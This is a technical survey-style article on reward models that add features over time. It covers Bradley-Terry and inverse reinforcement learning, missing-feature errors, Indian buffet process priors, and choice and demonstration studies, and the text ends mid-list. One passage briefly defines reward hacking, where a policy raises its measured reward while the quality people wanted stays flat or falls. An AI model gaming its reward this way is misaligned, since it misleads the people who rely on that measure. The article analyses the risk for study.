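# Reward models that add new features over time, and the risks of an unbounded feature inventory

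## Rewards built from features, and three ways the list can grow

A reward model is a function that takes an outcome, such as a robot's path across a kitchen or a chatbot's answer to a question, and returns a number that is higher for outcomes people prefer. Engineers use reward models when nobody can write the goal down exactly. They collect evidence of what people want, fit the function to it, and then train a second system, the policy, to get a high score. The score can depend only on properties of the outcome that the reward model can represent. Those properties are its features, and the set of them at any given time is its feature inventory.

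Most methods fix the list of features before learning starts. Others let it grow as evidence comes in, some with no upper limit. The argument for growth is that designers rarely know every relevant feature in advance. But a model that can add features may add ones that nobody cares about or that the policy can exploit.

### Weights, choices and demonstrations

The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

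r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wK·fK

Each f measures something about the outcome, each w sets how much that feature raises or lowers the reward, and K is the number of features. For example, a traveller might score trips on price (in hundreds of euros) and comfort (from 0 to 10), with weights of −1 on price and 0.5 on comfort. A €200 train with a comfort of 8 has a reward of −2 + 4 = 2. A €100 economy flight with a comfort of 4 has a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, one point lower than the train.

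Few travellers could state those weights, but most can say which of two trips they prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two by turning rewards into the probability of a choice:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A gap of one point means the traveller picks the better trip 73% of the time, and a gap of three points means 95%. Learning uses the same formula to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this training objective constrains only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every trip changes no prediction. So we can't learn how much a feature matters to the traveller from choices between options that all share it. If every trip on offer goes by rail, for example, we can't learn what the traveller thinks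 of flying.

The Bradley-Terry formula has a known defect. In *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006) repeat the psychologist Amos Tversky's example of someone who likes Paris and Rome equally, but would always choose Paris with a small bonus over Paris alone. Under Bradley-Terry, "always" requires a large gap in reward, and that gap also makes Paris with the bonus beat Rome nearly every time. A real person would still choose almost evenly between Rome and Paris with the bonus. Görür and colleagues therefore use a rule in which only the features that the two options do not share affect the choice. Most reward models for language models still use Bradley-Terry.

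Demonstrations are the other main source of evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and a model of the environment, and infers the reward. It usually assumes that people are roughly but not perfectly rational, so that the probability of a demonstration rises with the exponential of its reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to every possible course of action. However, infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal.

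Bayesian methods deal with this by considering many candidate rewards and assigning each a probability. The prior is the set of probabilities before the data arrive, and the posterior is the set after updating on the data. Suppose a modeller starts out thinking the traveller's weight on comfort is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The traveller has a 73% chance of choosing the train if the weight is 0.5, and a 35% chance if it is 0.1. Seeing the traveller choose the train once raises the probability that the weight is 0.5 from 50% to 67%, and seeing it three times in a row raises it to 90%.

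A prior over feature weights can reflect how clearly a user's demonstrations taught each feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop, a person and an apple. In the demonstrations, the user was careful around the laptop but paid little attention to the distance from the person. The method builds a prior that is narrow for the laptop weight, flat for the person weight and concentrated near zero for the apple weight, so the robot next asks about the person. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

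### What happens when a feature is missing

A different traveller is indifferent to comfort and dislikes flying because of its emissions. Their true weights are −1 on price, 0 on comfort and −2 on any flight. The model still has only the price and comfort features. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume its weight on price is already correct.

Offered the train or the economy flight, the traveller scores them −2 and −3 and takes the train 73% of the time. A comfort weight of 0.5 predicts exactly that rate, so 0.5 is where the fit lands. More choices between the same two trips only narrow the posterior around the wrong value. The damage shows when new options come up:

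| Trip | Price (€100s) | Comfort | Flight | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 2 | 8 | no | 2 | −2 |
| Economy flight | 1 | 4 | yes | 1 | −3 |
| Business-class flight | 2 | 9 | yes | 2.5 | −4 |
| Night coach | 1 | 3 | no | 0.5 | −1 |

The fitted model predicts that the traveller will choose the business-class flight over the coach 88% of the time, but the traveller takes the coach 95% of the time. The model has no feature for flying, so it fitted the traveller's dislike of flying as a preference for comfort, because the comfortable option in the training choices was also the one that stayed on the ground.

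*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes the general form of the mistake, in which people give input based on their own features and the robot interprets it as if it were based on the robot's. A more flexible reward function does not fix this. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that any finite feature set rules out some possible rewards, whether the features are combined by a weighted sum or a neural network. A neural network that receives only price and comfort still cannot penalise flights as such.

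The same thing happens with real people and robots. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), twelve volunteers guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, across a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The volunteers were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the model had no feature for distance from the body. Demonstrations from one starting position fitted none of the available weightings, and the posterior spread almost evenly across them. From another, some paths that avoided the body also happened to avoid the laptop. For those paths, the inferred goal, with high confidence, was to stay away from the laptop.

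So the error falls on a known feature that correlates with the missing one. If there is no such feature, the input looks like noise, which can still do harm if the learning rule treats it as informative. In another test by Bobu and colleagues, a person kept turning the cup upright while the model could represent only distance from the table. The standard update rule changed the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

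Tracking uncertainty is no protection by itself, because a posterior compares the candidates with one another and does not include the option "none of these". Bobu and colleagues added a confidence parameter that drops when every candidate explains the input badly. This reduced unintended learning from corrections, but it did not detect the problem in the laptop case, where a wrong candidate explained the input well.

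### Three sources of new features

A fuller inventory is the obvious remedy, and methods differ in where the new features come from.

Some methods build composite features from features they already have. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim start with yes-or-no "atomic" features supplied by an expert and join them with "and" and "not". In one of their test worlds, an agent on a grid earns 1 for being close to objects of two particular colours, loses 2 for being close to the first colour but not the second, and gets nothing elsewhere. A weighted sum can reproduce these rewards only if it includes combinations of the two conditions. With M atomic features there are at most 3^M composites, since each atom can appear, appear negated or be left out. Ten atoms therefore allow up to 59,049 composites, though Choi and Kim treat the number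 as unbounded, using a prior called the Indian buffet process.

The expert's list of atoms never grows, though. If it has no atom for flights, no composite will include them. For this reason, *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) classes an IRL method of this kind as feature selection rather than feature learning.

A second group of methods infers hidden features from the data alone. The model of Görür and colleagues uses only counts of how often each option beat each other option. It returns a table showing which options have which features, with a weight for each feature. In principle, such a model could detect the traveller's dislike of flying without anyone having mentioned aircraft. But the features have no names, so a researcher has to look at which options share a feature and guess what it means. The table also covers only the options in the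 data, so it has no entries for a trip that nobody has yet chosen or rejected.

Finally, a person or a language model can supply a feature directly. In the method of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, a person teaches "distance from the laptop" by holding the robot's arm over the laptop and moving it away, several times in different directions. The robot learns a function whose value falls along each path and adds it to the inventory. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user instead calls out "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model writes code for a laptop feature, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. Language models can also write rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for grading answers.

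These categories overlap. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives readable principles from an existing set of human choices and has AI annotators evaluate them. It therefore uses the same kind of evidence as hidden-feature models but expresses its features in words.

### More types of people is a different kind of growth

Another family of models, easily confused with these, adds reward functions rather than features, also without a fixed limit. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, a prior that can sort items into any number of groups, to infer how many reward functions lie behind a set of demonstrations. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, explicitly separate reward functions from features. Each "human type", a group of people who share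 one reward model, has its own weights, but all types use the same "shared, known feature representation".

A model whose only features are price and comfort can represent a thousand kinds of traveller, each with different weights on the two, but it can't represent one who objects to flying. It would most likely classify that traveller as someone who values comfort highly.

Sun and colleagues' paper uses a fixed feature map, and recent work still makes a similar assumption. Merker and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take the set of candidate features as given, though they allow that some may be irrelevant.

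### Reward models without a written list

Many current reward models have no readable list of features. A typical one for chatbots is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with a "value head", which turns the network's last internal activations into a single number. That number is still a weighted sum, but of activations that training has shaped and nobody has named, so the feature inventory is implicit. The inventory is also implicit in deep IRL, which learns rewards directly from raw observations. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues object that deep IRL needs large amounts of varied data, because a flexible network can fit the same few demonstrations in many ways.

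A list can also be recovered afterwards. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) insert a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary is sixteen times the width of the layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of the feature activations. Another language model, GPT-4o, describes each feature based on the texts that activate it. For example, one feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. This makes the inventory explicit, but its size is fixed before reward training begins. The descriptions also show only what the model rewards, which may differ from what people care about.

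### Three views and four disagreements

One view is that the data should set the number of features, because any number chosen beforehand is a guess. Another is that the list should grow only when a person's behaviour or words show that something is missing. A third is that the list should stay short, because every extra feature can correlate with people's choices by chance. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) supports the third view. It found that a simulated robot arm's performance fell almost linearly as the number of irrelevant features in the reward model's input increased.

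These views differ on four questions. The most direct is whether models that can keep adding features will add spurious ones, which receive weight even though the person does not care about them.

Another question is identifiability, or whether we could determine which features are real even if we observed unlimited choices. The trip example gives some reason to doubt it. If the model includes a flight feature, a comfort weight of 0.5 with no penalty for flying fits the choices between train and economy flight exactly as well as a flight penalty of 2 with no weight on comfort.

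People also disagree about how new features affect reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward while the quality that people wanted stays flat or falls. Added features may close loopholes or open new ones.

The last question concerns changes to an agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world and in which its goals are stated. A weight learned under the old concepts may mean something different under the new ones.

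## Letting data set the number of features: the priors

To infer a traveller's hidden features from choices between trips, a modeller has to decide how many features to look for. A common approach is to fit the model with two features, then three, and so on, and keep the version that predicts best. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, object that this assumes a single finite list of features is the correct description. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, give the example of patients and their symptoms. The hidden causes include known diseases, diseases nobody has identified, and genetic and environmental factors. A modeller has no good reason to settle on 12 causes rather than 15, and the next patient may have one that no earlier patient had.

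They propose treating the number of features as unknown. The model uses a table with a row for each item (here, each trip) and a column for each possible yes-or-no feature, such as "involves a flight". A cell holds 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The table has infinitely many columns, but any finite set of items uses only some of them. The size of the feature inventory is the number of columns with at least one 1, so a prior over such tables is also a prior over the number of features. After seeing the data, the modeller has a probability for five features, another for six, and so on.

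The hard part is finding a prior that covers infinitely wide tables and that a computer can still work with. Griffiths and Ghahramani found one by adapting an older prior over ways to sort items into groups.

### Sorting items into groups

The older prior is the Chinese restaurant process. The Berkeley statisticians Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins named it after San Francisco's Chinese restaurants, which seemed to have room for any number of people. Customers (the items) enter one at a time and sit at tables (the groups), and the restaurant never runs out of tables. Customer i joins a table of m people with probability m/(i − 1 + α) and starts a new table with probability α/(i − 1 + α), where α is the concentration parameter.

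With α = 2, the second customer starts a new table with probability 2/3, and the eleventh with probability 1/6. The expected number of occupied tables is about 4.0 after 10 customers and 8.4 after 100. New customers are more likely to join larger tables, so a typical result is a few big groups and several small ones.

The Dirichlet process produces the same groupings in a different way. It first draws a share for every possible group and then assigns each item to a group at random according to those shares. The shares are the lengths of pieces broken from a stick of length one, where each new piece is broken off what remains and the breaking continues forever. With α = 2, each break removes a third of the remaining stick on average, so the average lengths are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, which add up to one.

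The drawback is that each item belongs to exactly one group. A trip can be cheap, slow and by air, and a grouping model needs a separate group for each such combination. Ten yes-or-no features could require 1,024 groups, and whatever the model learns about flying in one group does not carry over to the others. Ghahramani and colleagues also consider models that divide an item among several features, but in those models more of one feature means less of the others, which makes little sense for price and flying.

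### The Indian buffet process

The Indian buffet process (IBP) lets an item have any number of features. Griffiths and Ghahramani, in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, named it after the lunchtime buffets of London's Indian restaurants, which seemed to offer endless dishes. Customers are again the items, and dishes are the features. The table fills up row by row:

1. The first item gets a Poisson(α) number of features.
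2. Each later item, item i, takes each existing feature with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier items that have it. It decides on each feature separately.
3. Item i then gets a Poisson(α/i) number of new features, which no earlier item had.

A Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events, and the number in brackets is its mean. A Poisson(2) draw is 0 in 14% of cases, 1 in 27%, 2 in 27%, 3 in 18% and 4 or more in 14%.

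Here is one possible outcome for three trips with α = 2:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trip 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Trip 4 will have feature A with probability 3/4, and B, C and D with probability 1/4 each. It will also add half a new feature on average. Its expected total is therefore two features, the same as for the first trip.

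The IBP is a prior only over which items have which features, and it assigns no meaning or importance to those features. A second prior covers the features' weights, and a likelihood, such as a rule for how people choose, connects the features and weights to the data. The choice model of Görür and colleagues has this structure.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all tables, so the usual method is Gibbs sampling, which starts from a guess and revises one cell at a time. For each cell, the sampler computes how well the data fit with a 1 there and with a 0, and weights each result by its prior probability. The prior probability of a 1 is the number of other items with the feature, divided by N, the total number of items. The sampler deletes columns that become empty. It can also add new features to each item, with a Poisson(α/N) prior on the number added.

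Griffiths and Ghahramani tried this on 100 webcam photographs of up to four objects: a $20 bill, a Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a mobile phone. The sampler started with one feature and settled at about seven after about 100 passes. The four most common features matched the presence or absence of the four objects perfectly. The other three captured slight differences in where the objects lay. Those differences were in the pixels, but someone listing what was in the photographs would have stopped at four. The same problem is worse for a reward model, because it can add features for real patterns that don't matter to anyone.

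### Where the two probabilities come from

The m/i and α/i in these rules may look arbitrary, but they follow from an ordinary model with a fixed number of features, K, when K goes to infinity. In the finite model, each feature k has its own probability πk, and every item has the feature with that probability:

πk ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

zik ~ Bernoulli(πk)

Here zik is the cell for item i and feature k. The beta distribution is a standard prior for an unknown probability. With α/K as its first parameter, it makes most features' probabilities very close to zero when K is large. For α = 2 and K = 1,000, about 99% of the features have less than a 1% chance of belonging to any given item. This limits the number of features per item, which has an expected value of α/(1 + α/K). For α = 2, the expected value is 1.67 when K = 10 and 1.996 when K = 1,000, and it approaches 2 as K grows.

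Now suppose that m of the first i − 1 items have some feature. Updating the beta prior on those observations gives the probability that item i has it too:

P(zik = 1) = (m + α/K) / (i + α/K)

If m is at least 1, the α/K terms vanish as K grows, leaving m/i. If m is 0, the probability is roughly α/(K·i), which is tiny. But there are about K unused features, so item i gains α/i of them on average. A count of many independent, unlikely events follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the third rule.

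There is one technical catch. As K grows, the probability of any particular table goes to zero, because the same pattern could sit in any of ever more columns. Griffiths and Ghahramani therefore treat tables that differ only in the order of their columns as one table. Its probability has a limit:

P(Z) = [α^K⁺ / ∏ Kh!] · e^(−α·H) · ∏ [(mk − 1)! (N − mk)! / N!]

K⁺ is the number of features in use, mk is the number of items with feature k, and H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Kh is the number of columns with the pattern h of zeros and ones.

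The IBP also has a version of the broken stick. In the Dirichlet process, the pieces broken off are the groups' shares. Griffiths and Ghahramani report a later finding that the lengths of stick *left over* after each break are the probabilities of the IBP's features, from the most common to the rarest. With α = 2, these lengths average 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on. The averages add up to two, which is possible because an item can have several features at once.

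### How fast the inventory grows

The growth law follows directly from the third rule. The first item brings α features on average, the second α/2, the third α/3, so after N items the expected total is

α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N).

For α = 2, the expected total is about 5.9 features after 10 items, 10.4 after 100 and 19.6 after 10,000. For large N, it grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase in data adds about 4.6 features. The total never stops growing, but the 10,000th item adds only 0.0002 new features on average. The actual total follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 at 10,000 items.

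The expected number of features held by exactly m items is α/m. Griffiths and Ghahramani show that, for any particular set of m items out of N, the number of features that only those items share is Poisson with mean α(m − 1)!(N − m)!/N!. There are N!/(m!(N − m)!) such sets, and multiplying the two gives α/m. With three trips and α = 2, for example, each trip has 2/3 of a feature to itself on average, for a total of 2 over the three trips. Each pair shares an average of 1/3 of a feature that the third trip lacks, for a total of 1 over the three pairs. All three trips share an average of 2/3 of a feature. The overall total is 3.67, which matches the growth law.

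The result does not depend on N. With α = 2, the expected number of features that belong to only one item is two, whether there are ten items or ten million. The features in this group change as items arrive. Item i has a 1/i chance of sharing each existing single-item feature, so on average 2/i of them leave the group and 2/i new ones replace them.

This matters for reward learning because the evidence for a feature that only one trip has comes entirely from choices involving that trip. That makes it hard to tell a real concern from an oddity of the trip or a few careless answers. Such features make up 34% of the expected inventory at 10 items and still 10% at 10,000.

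These figures describe the prior, before the model has seen any choices. Data can push the number of features up or down, but not always to the right number. For Dirichlet process models, statisticians have proved that the posterior can keep too many groups no matter how much data arrives.

### A prior as a policy on new concepts

A prior of this kind is in effect a policy on when to add a new feature, and α is its main parameter. α controls both the expected number of features per item and the expected size of the inventory, so raising it from 2 to 4 doubles both. A modeller may well want many features per item drawn from a small shared inventory, but the plain IBP can't express that.

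Ghahramani and colleagues add a second parameter, β, which lets the total number of features vary while the average per item remains α. The plain IBP has β = 1. Item i now takes an existing feature with probability m/(β + i − 1) and gets Poisson(αβ/(β + i − 1)) new ones. Nearly all items share the same few features when β is close to zero, but as β grows very large, almost every item has features of its own and the total approaches N times α.

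Another option is to put a prior on α and let the data inform it. In the photograph experiment, Griffiths and Ghahramani started α at 1 and had the sampler revise it along with everything else. P(Z) depends on α only through α^K⁺ · e^(−α·H), so for a given table the best-fitting α is the number of features divided by H. If 100 trips show 20 features, the best-fitting α is 20/5.19, or about 3.9, and the next 900 trips should add about nine more features. A prior on α therefore lets the data set the speed of growth, but the growth is still logarithmic.

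Logarithmic growth is too slow for some data. In *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, Teh and Görür add a parameter σ between 0 and 1, along with a parameter c that affects how widely items share features. After n items, the next one takes a feature that m earlier items have with probability (m − σ)/(n + c). Subtracting σ lowers this probability proportionally more for rare features. With σ = 0.5, it falls by half for a feature that one item has, but by only 0.5% for a feature that 100 items have. New features arrive faster to compensate, so the number of features per item is still Poisson(α), while the total number of features grows like N^σ over N items.

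This prior suits text data. Teh and Görür treated newsgroup posts as items and the words in them as features, and estimated σ at about 0.47. Their power-law version matched the growth in vocabulary much better than the IBP without σ, but the better fit did little for prediction. With a small training set, it correctly identified which of 20 newsgroups a post came from 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the IBP without σ. With a larger training set, both scored 85.5%. *Gibbs-type Indian buffet processes* (Heaukulani and Roy, 2015) places both versions in a wider family that offers more kinds of power-law growth.

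Ohn (2022), in *The convergent Indian buffet process*, argues instead that the standard versions can produce many unnecessary features when the real number is finite. Ohn gives the example of stock returns, which may depend on only a few economic sources however many stocks one studies. The convergent IBP first draws the number of features, K, from a Poisson distribution with mean γ. It then draws a probability for each feature from a fixed Beta(a, κ + 1) distribution, and each item has the feature with that probability. As items are added, the common features appear first and then the rare ones, until few or none remain. The expected number of features in use rises towards γ but never exceeds it. The modeller still doesn't have to set a maximum, because the Poisson distribution has no upper limit.

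The table below compares the expected inventories under these priors, each set to give two features per item on average.

| Prior | 10 items | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IBP, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Convergent IBP, γ = 10, a = 1, κ = 3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Plain IBP | 5.9 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| Two-parameter IBP, β = 5 | 11.7 | 31.4 | 77 |
| Power-law IBP, σ = 0.5, c = 1 | 10.8 | 41.3 | 447 |

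So letting the data set the number of features still leaves much to the modeller, who chooses the prior. Five priors that match on the typical trip differ by a factor of 77 in the size of the inventory at 10,000 trips. On small datasets, the convergent version gives more features than the plain IBP, despite its ceiling. The gap between priors is even wider for features that belong to only one trip, so the choice of prior matters most where the data provide the least evidence. Under the power-law prior, the share of such features in the inventory tends towards σ, so with σ = 0.5 about half of the 447 features would belong to one trip each, compared with two features under the plain IBP.

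In every row of the table, the number of features per item follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of two, 14% of trips would have no features. Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015), in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes*, trace the Poisson distribution to the independence of the columns, since many independent yes-or-no draws always add up to a Poisson count in the limit. They point out that we often know more about the number of features than this distribution reflects. A news article has at least one topic, and whoever made an audio recording may know exactly how many people speak in it.

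The restricted IBP accepts any distribution over the number of features per item. One way to build it is to generate rows with the ordinary IBP and keep each row with a probability that depends on how many features it has. The sampler has to count the rejected rows too, because the m/i rule gives the wrong probabilities when applied to the kept rows alone. The columns are no longer independent. For example, if every trip has exactly three features and we have found three in one trip, the rest must be absent from it.

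The restriction also makes it impossible to determine the features' underlying probabilities, even with infinitely many items, because multiplying every feature's odds by the same constant does not change the distribution of the table. Similarly, adding ten points to every trip's reward does not change the traveller's choices.

### Exchangeability, and concepts that arrive late

The IBP isn't a model of learning over time, even though the rules above fill the table one item at a time. The formula for P(Z) depends on how many items have each feature but not on the order of the items, so shuffling the rows doesn't change the probability. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

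In the Chinese restaurant process, the probability of a seating arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which customers arrive. For example, with α = 2 and three customers, the probability that the first two share a table and the third sits alone is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that the first and third share a table and the second sits alone is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

Exchangeability makes the computation manageable. The sampler can treat any item as the last to arrive, so it can use the last item's rule for every cell. Every item also has a Poisson(α) number of features, because any item could have come first. In *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012) remark that modellers sometimes assume exchangeability purely for computational convenience.

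But the assumption implies that the underlying set of features never changes, even as the list of observed features grows. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an exchangeable process is equivalent to one that draws some hidden quantities once, at the start, and then uses them to generate each item independently. For the IBP, these quantities are the probabilities of all the features, including those that no item has shown yet. A feature that first appears on trip 500 was therefore just as likely to appear on trip 1.

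That fits badly when concepts really are new. Suppose a travel site starts labeling some trips "high-emissions" after the first 500, and 10 of the next 20 trips get the label. Under the IBP, the probability that trip 521 has the label is 10/521, or about 2%, although the recent rate is 50%. This is because the IBP counts the first 500 trips as unlabeled, even though the label didn't exist yet.

The arrival of new features has the same problem. With α = 2, the expected number of new features in trips 501 to 1,000 is only 1.4, and the probability of four or more is about 5%. If travellers acquire several new concerns in that period, the data have to outweigh a prior that gives this a low probability.

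Di Benedetto, Caron and Teh (2020) point out in *Non-exchangeable feature allocation models with sublinear growth of the feature sizes* that if a feature's probability never changes, the number of items that have it must grow in proportion to the data. In their example, the items are films and the features are actors. If the number of films doubles, Meryl Streep appears in twice as many under an exchangeable model, and no actor can keep up that growth forever.

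In their alternative, features become available over time, and each one's chance of appearing in a given item declines. A parameter ξ controls the departure from exchangeability. The number of items with a given feature grows like N^(1/(1 + ξ)), so it is again proportional to N when ξ = 0 and grows like √N when ξ = 1. The total number of features also grows faster than under the plain IBP, like √N times the logarithm of N when ξ = 1 and σ = 0.

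Di Benedetto and colleagues compared this model with the three-parameter IBP by predicting how often known features would recur in later data. For actors in films, their model's squared error was 21.3, against 36.8 for the IBP. For preprint authors, it was 8.0 against 14.0. For words in Amazon film reviews, the two models did equally well, and the estimate of ξ was 0.01. Common words keep appearing at a steady rate, so assuming exchangeability doesn't make the predictions worse there. All of these features were visible in the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden features in people's preferences would behave like words or like actors.

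Other models also relax exchangeability. In the Markov IBP, which Griffiths and Ghahramani describe in their review, each feature can switch on or off from one item to the next, so neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. Miller and colleagues arrange the items on a tree and make close relatives likely to share features. Two flights on the same route would then be more likely to share features than a flight and a coach, even before any choices are observed. Fitting the tree model takes only slightly longer than fitting the ordinary IBP. However, the modeller has to supply the tree in advance, and a tree that separates flights from coaches already contains the flight feature that the model was supposed to discover.

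## Letting data set the number of features: studies of choices and demonstrations

To learn features from a person's choices, a modeller has to combine the IBP with a rule that turns features into choice probabilities. Görür and colleagues took their rule from elimination by aspects, a theory Tversky published in 1972. In this theory, someone facing several options picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and rules out every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains.

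For two options, the theory gives a formula:

P(i over j) = Σ wk·fik·(1 − fjk) / [Σ wk·fik·(1 − fjk) + Σ wk·fjk·(1 − fik)]

Here fik is 1 if option i has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and wk is the feature's weight. The numerator is the total weight of the features that i has and j lacks. The denominator adds the weights of the features that j has and i lacks. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which no two options share a feature, with each option's total weight in place of e^r.

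All the weights are positive, so a feature can only make an option more attractive. The model would have to represent a traveller's dislike of flying as a liking for some feature that trains and coaches have and flights lack.

The formula also implies that people always choose an option that has all the other's features plus at least one more. People occasionally make mistakes, so Görür and colleagues treat 1% of choices as coin flips.

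### One bonus, two features

Görür and colleagues first tried the model on artificial choices based on Tversky's example. There are four trips, to Paris and to Rome, each with or without a small bonus. Suppose each city has a weight of 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. Paris with the bonus always beats plain Paris, which has nothing that the other trip lacks. It beats plain Rome 1.1/(1.1 + 1) of the time, or 52%. (The paper's text sets the bonus at a hundredth of the city's weight, but its table of probabilities matches a tenth.)

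They simulated 100 choices for each of the six pairs and gave the sampler only the results. It found one feature that only the Paris trips share and another that only the Rome trips share. But it represented the bonus as two features with similar weights, one for Paris with the bonus and one for Rome with the bonus.

More choices between these trips could not have corrected this. If the two bonus trips share one bonus feature, it cancels when they are compared, leaving 1 against 1. If each has its own bonus feature, the comparison is 1.1 against 1.1. Both versions predict that each trip is chosen 50% of the time, and they also make the same predictions for the other five pairs.

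A computational fix probably pushed the result towards two features. The sampler sometimes got stuck because it changes the table in small steps, so Görür and colleagues gave every option its own permanent feature, in addition to the IBP features. A permanent feature's weight can shrink to almost nothing if the choices don't support it. This happened for plain Paris and plain Rome, while the permanent features of the other two trips represented the bonus.

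The difference matters for predicting choices about a new city. With a shared bonus feature, a modeller could predict that travellers would prefer Madrid with the bonus to plain Madrid, but two features that belong only to Paris and Rome give no basis for that prediction.

### Good predictions from an unreadable list

The real data came from an experiment that Rumelhart and Greeno published in 1971. They showed people two celebrities at a time and asked which one they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, which makes 36 pairs. The obvious description has 12 features, one for each celebrity and one for each profession. These features form a tree with a branch for each profession and three celebrities on each branch.

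Görür and colleagues fitted each model to 35 of the 36 pairs and predicted the remaining one, repeating this so that each pair was left out once. The scores below are average negative log likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Model | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | none | 17.57 |
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 4.66 |
| Elimination by aspects, number fixed at 12 | 12 | 4.50 |
| Elimination by aspects, number fixed at 15 | 15 | 4.31 |
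| Hand-built tree | 12 | 3.95 |
| Elimination by aspects with an IBP prior | 30–50 | 3.92 |
| Observed frequencies (best possible) | – | 2.89 |

The IBP model closed 42% of the gap between Bradley-Terry and the best possible score, about the same as the tree's 40%, even though it had no information about professions. The models with 12 and 15 features closed only 9% and 20% of the gap, although both had enough features to reproduce the tree. Görür and colleagues call this a strong argument for a nonparametric prior, since nobody can know beforehand how many features a model will need.

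However, the tree predicts just as well with 12 features. The extra features may have helped the sampler find a good fit without corresponding to anything people cared about in the celebrities. Görür and colleagues looked for the tree structure in the features the model had learned but couldn't see it.

The prior set the mean of α at 1, which gives an expected total of only 2.8 features for nine options. The choice data raised this more than tenfold, to between 30 and 50. This range is not a count of people's concerns, because some samples for the Paris and Rome trips included features shared by all the options, which have no effect on any choice.

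Görür and colleagues accept that different feature tables can produce the same choice probabilities, but say they were "interested in inferring the choice probabilities, not the 'true' features". They add that the model can still predict choices, measure how similar the options are, and group or rank them. This is a fair answer if the goal is to predict choices among the same nine celebrities. It is less convincing for a reward model, which has to score outcomes that nobody has compared yet. Two tables that give the same probabilities for every past choice can score a new outcome differently, as they would with Madrid.

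### Combining features that an expert supplies

Demonstrations allow another approach, in which an expert supplies a long list of simple features and the learner works out which combinations matter. One such method, FIRL, introduced in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), joins the expert's features with "and" and "not" and keeps the combinations that help explain the demonstrations.

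Dropping irrelevant features was as important as building new ones. Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost, which builds additional features but doesn't discard any. Both learned from a law-abiding driver on a simulated highway, who averaged a speed of 2.41 on a scale from 1 to 4. FIRL's policy averaged 2.31. MMPBoost's policy averaged 1.07, close to the minimum, and did no better than the same method without the additional features, because it had too many irrelevant features.

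Levine and colleagues then started MMPBoost with only one feature, which they knew to be relevant, and let it add others. The policy's average speed now matched the driver's exactly. But in videos, the policy sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the driver never did, so the match in average speed was misleading.

Choi and Kim built on FIRL in their 2013 method, which puts an IBP prior on the combinations. FIRL allows only one combination to apply in each state of the environment, while theirs allows several. The sampler repeats four steps:

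1. For each atomic feature, it decides whether the reward should use that feature at all.
2. For each atomic feature in each composite, it decides whether the feature appears as it is or with a "not".
3. For each atomic feature, it decides which existing composites should include it. It then proposes a few new composites, Poisson(α/M) in number for M atomic features, and accepts or rejects them according to how they change the fit.
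4. It proposes a small change to each weight and accepts or rejects it.

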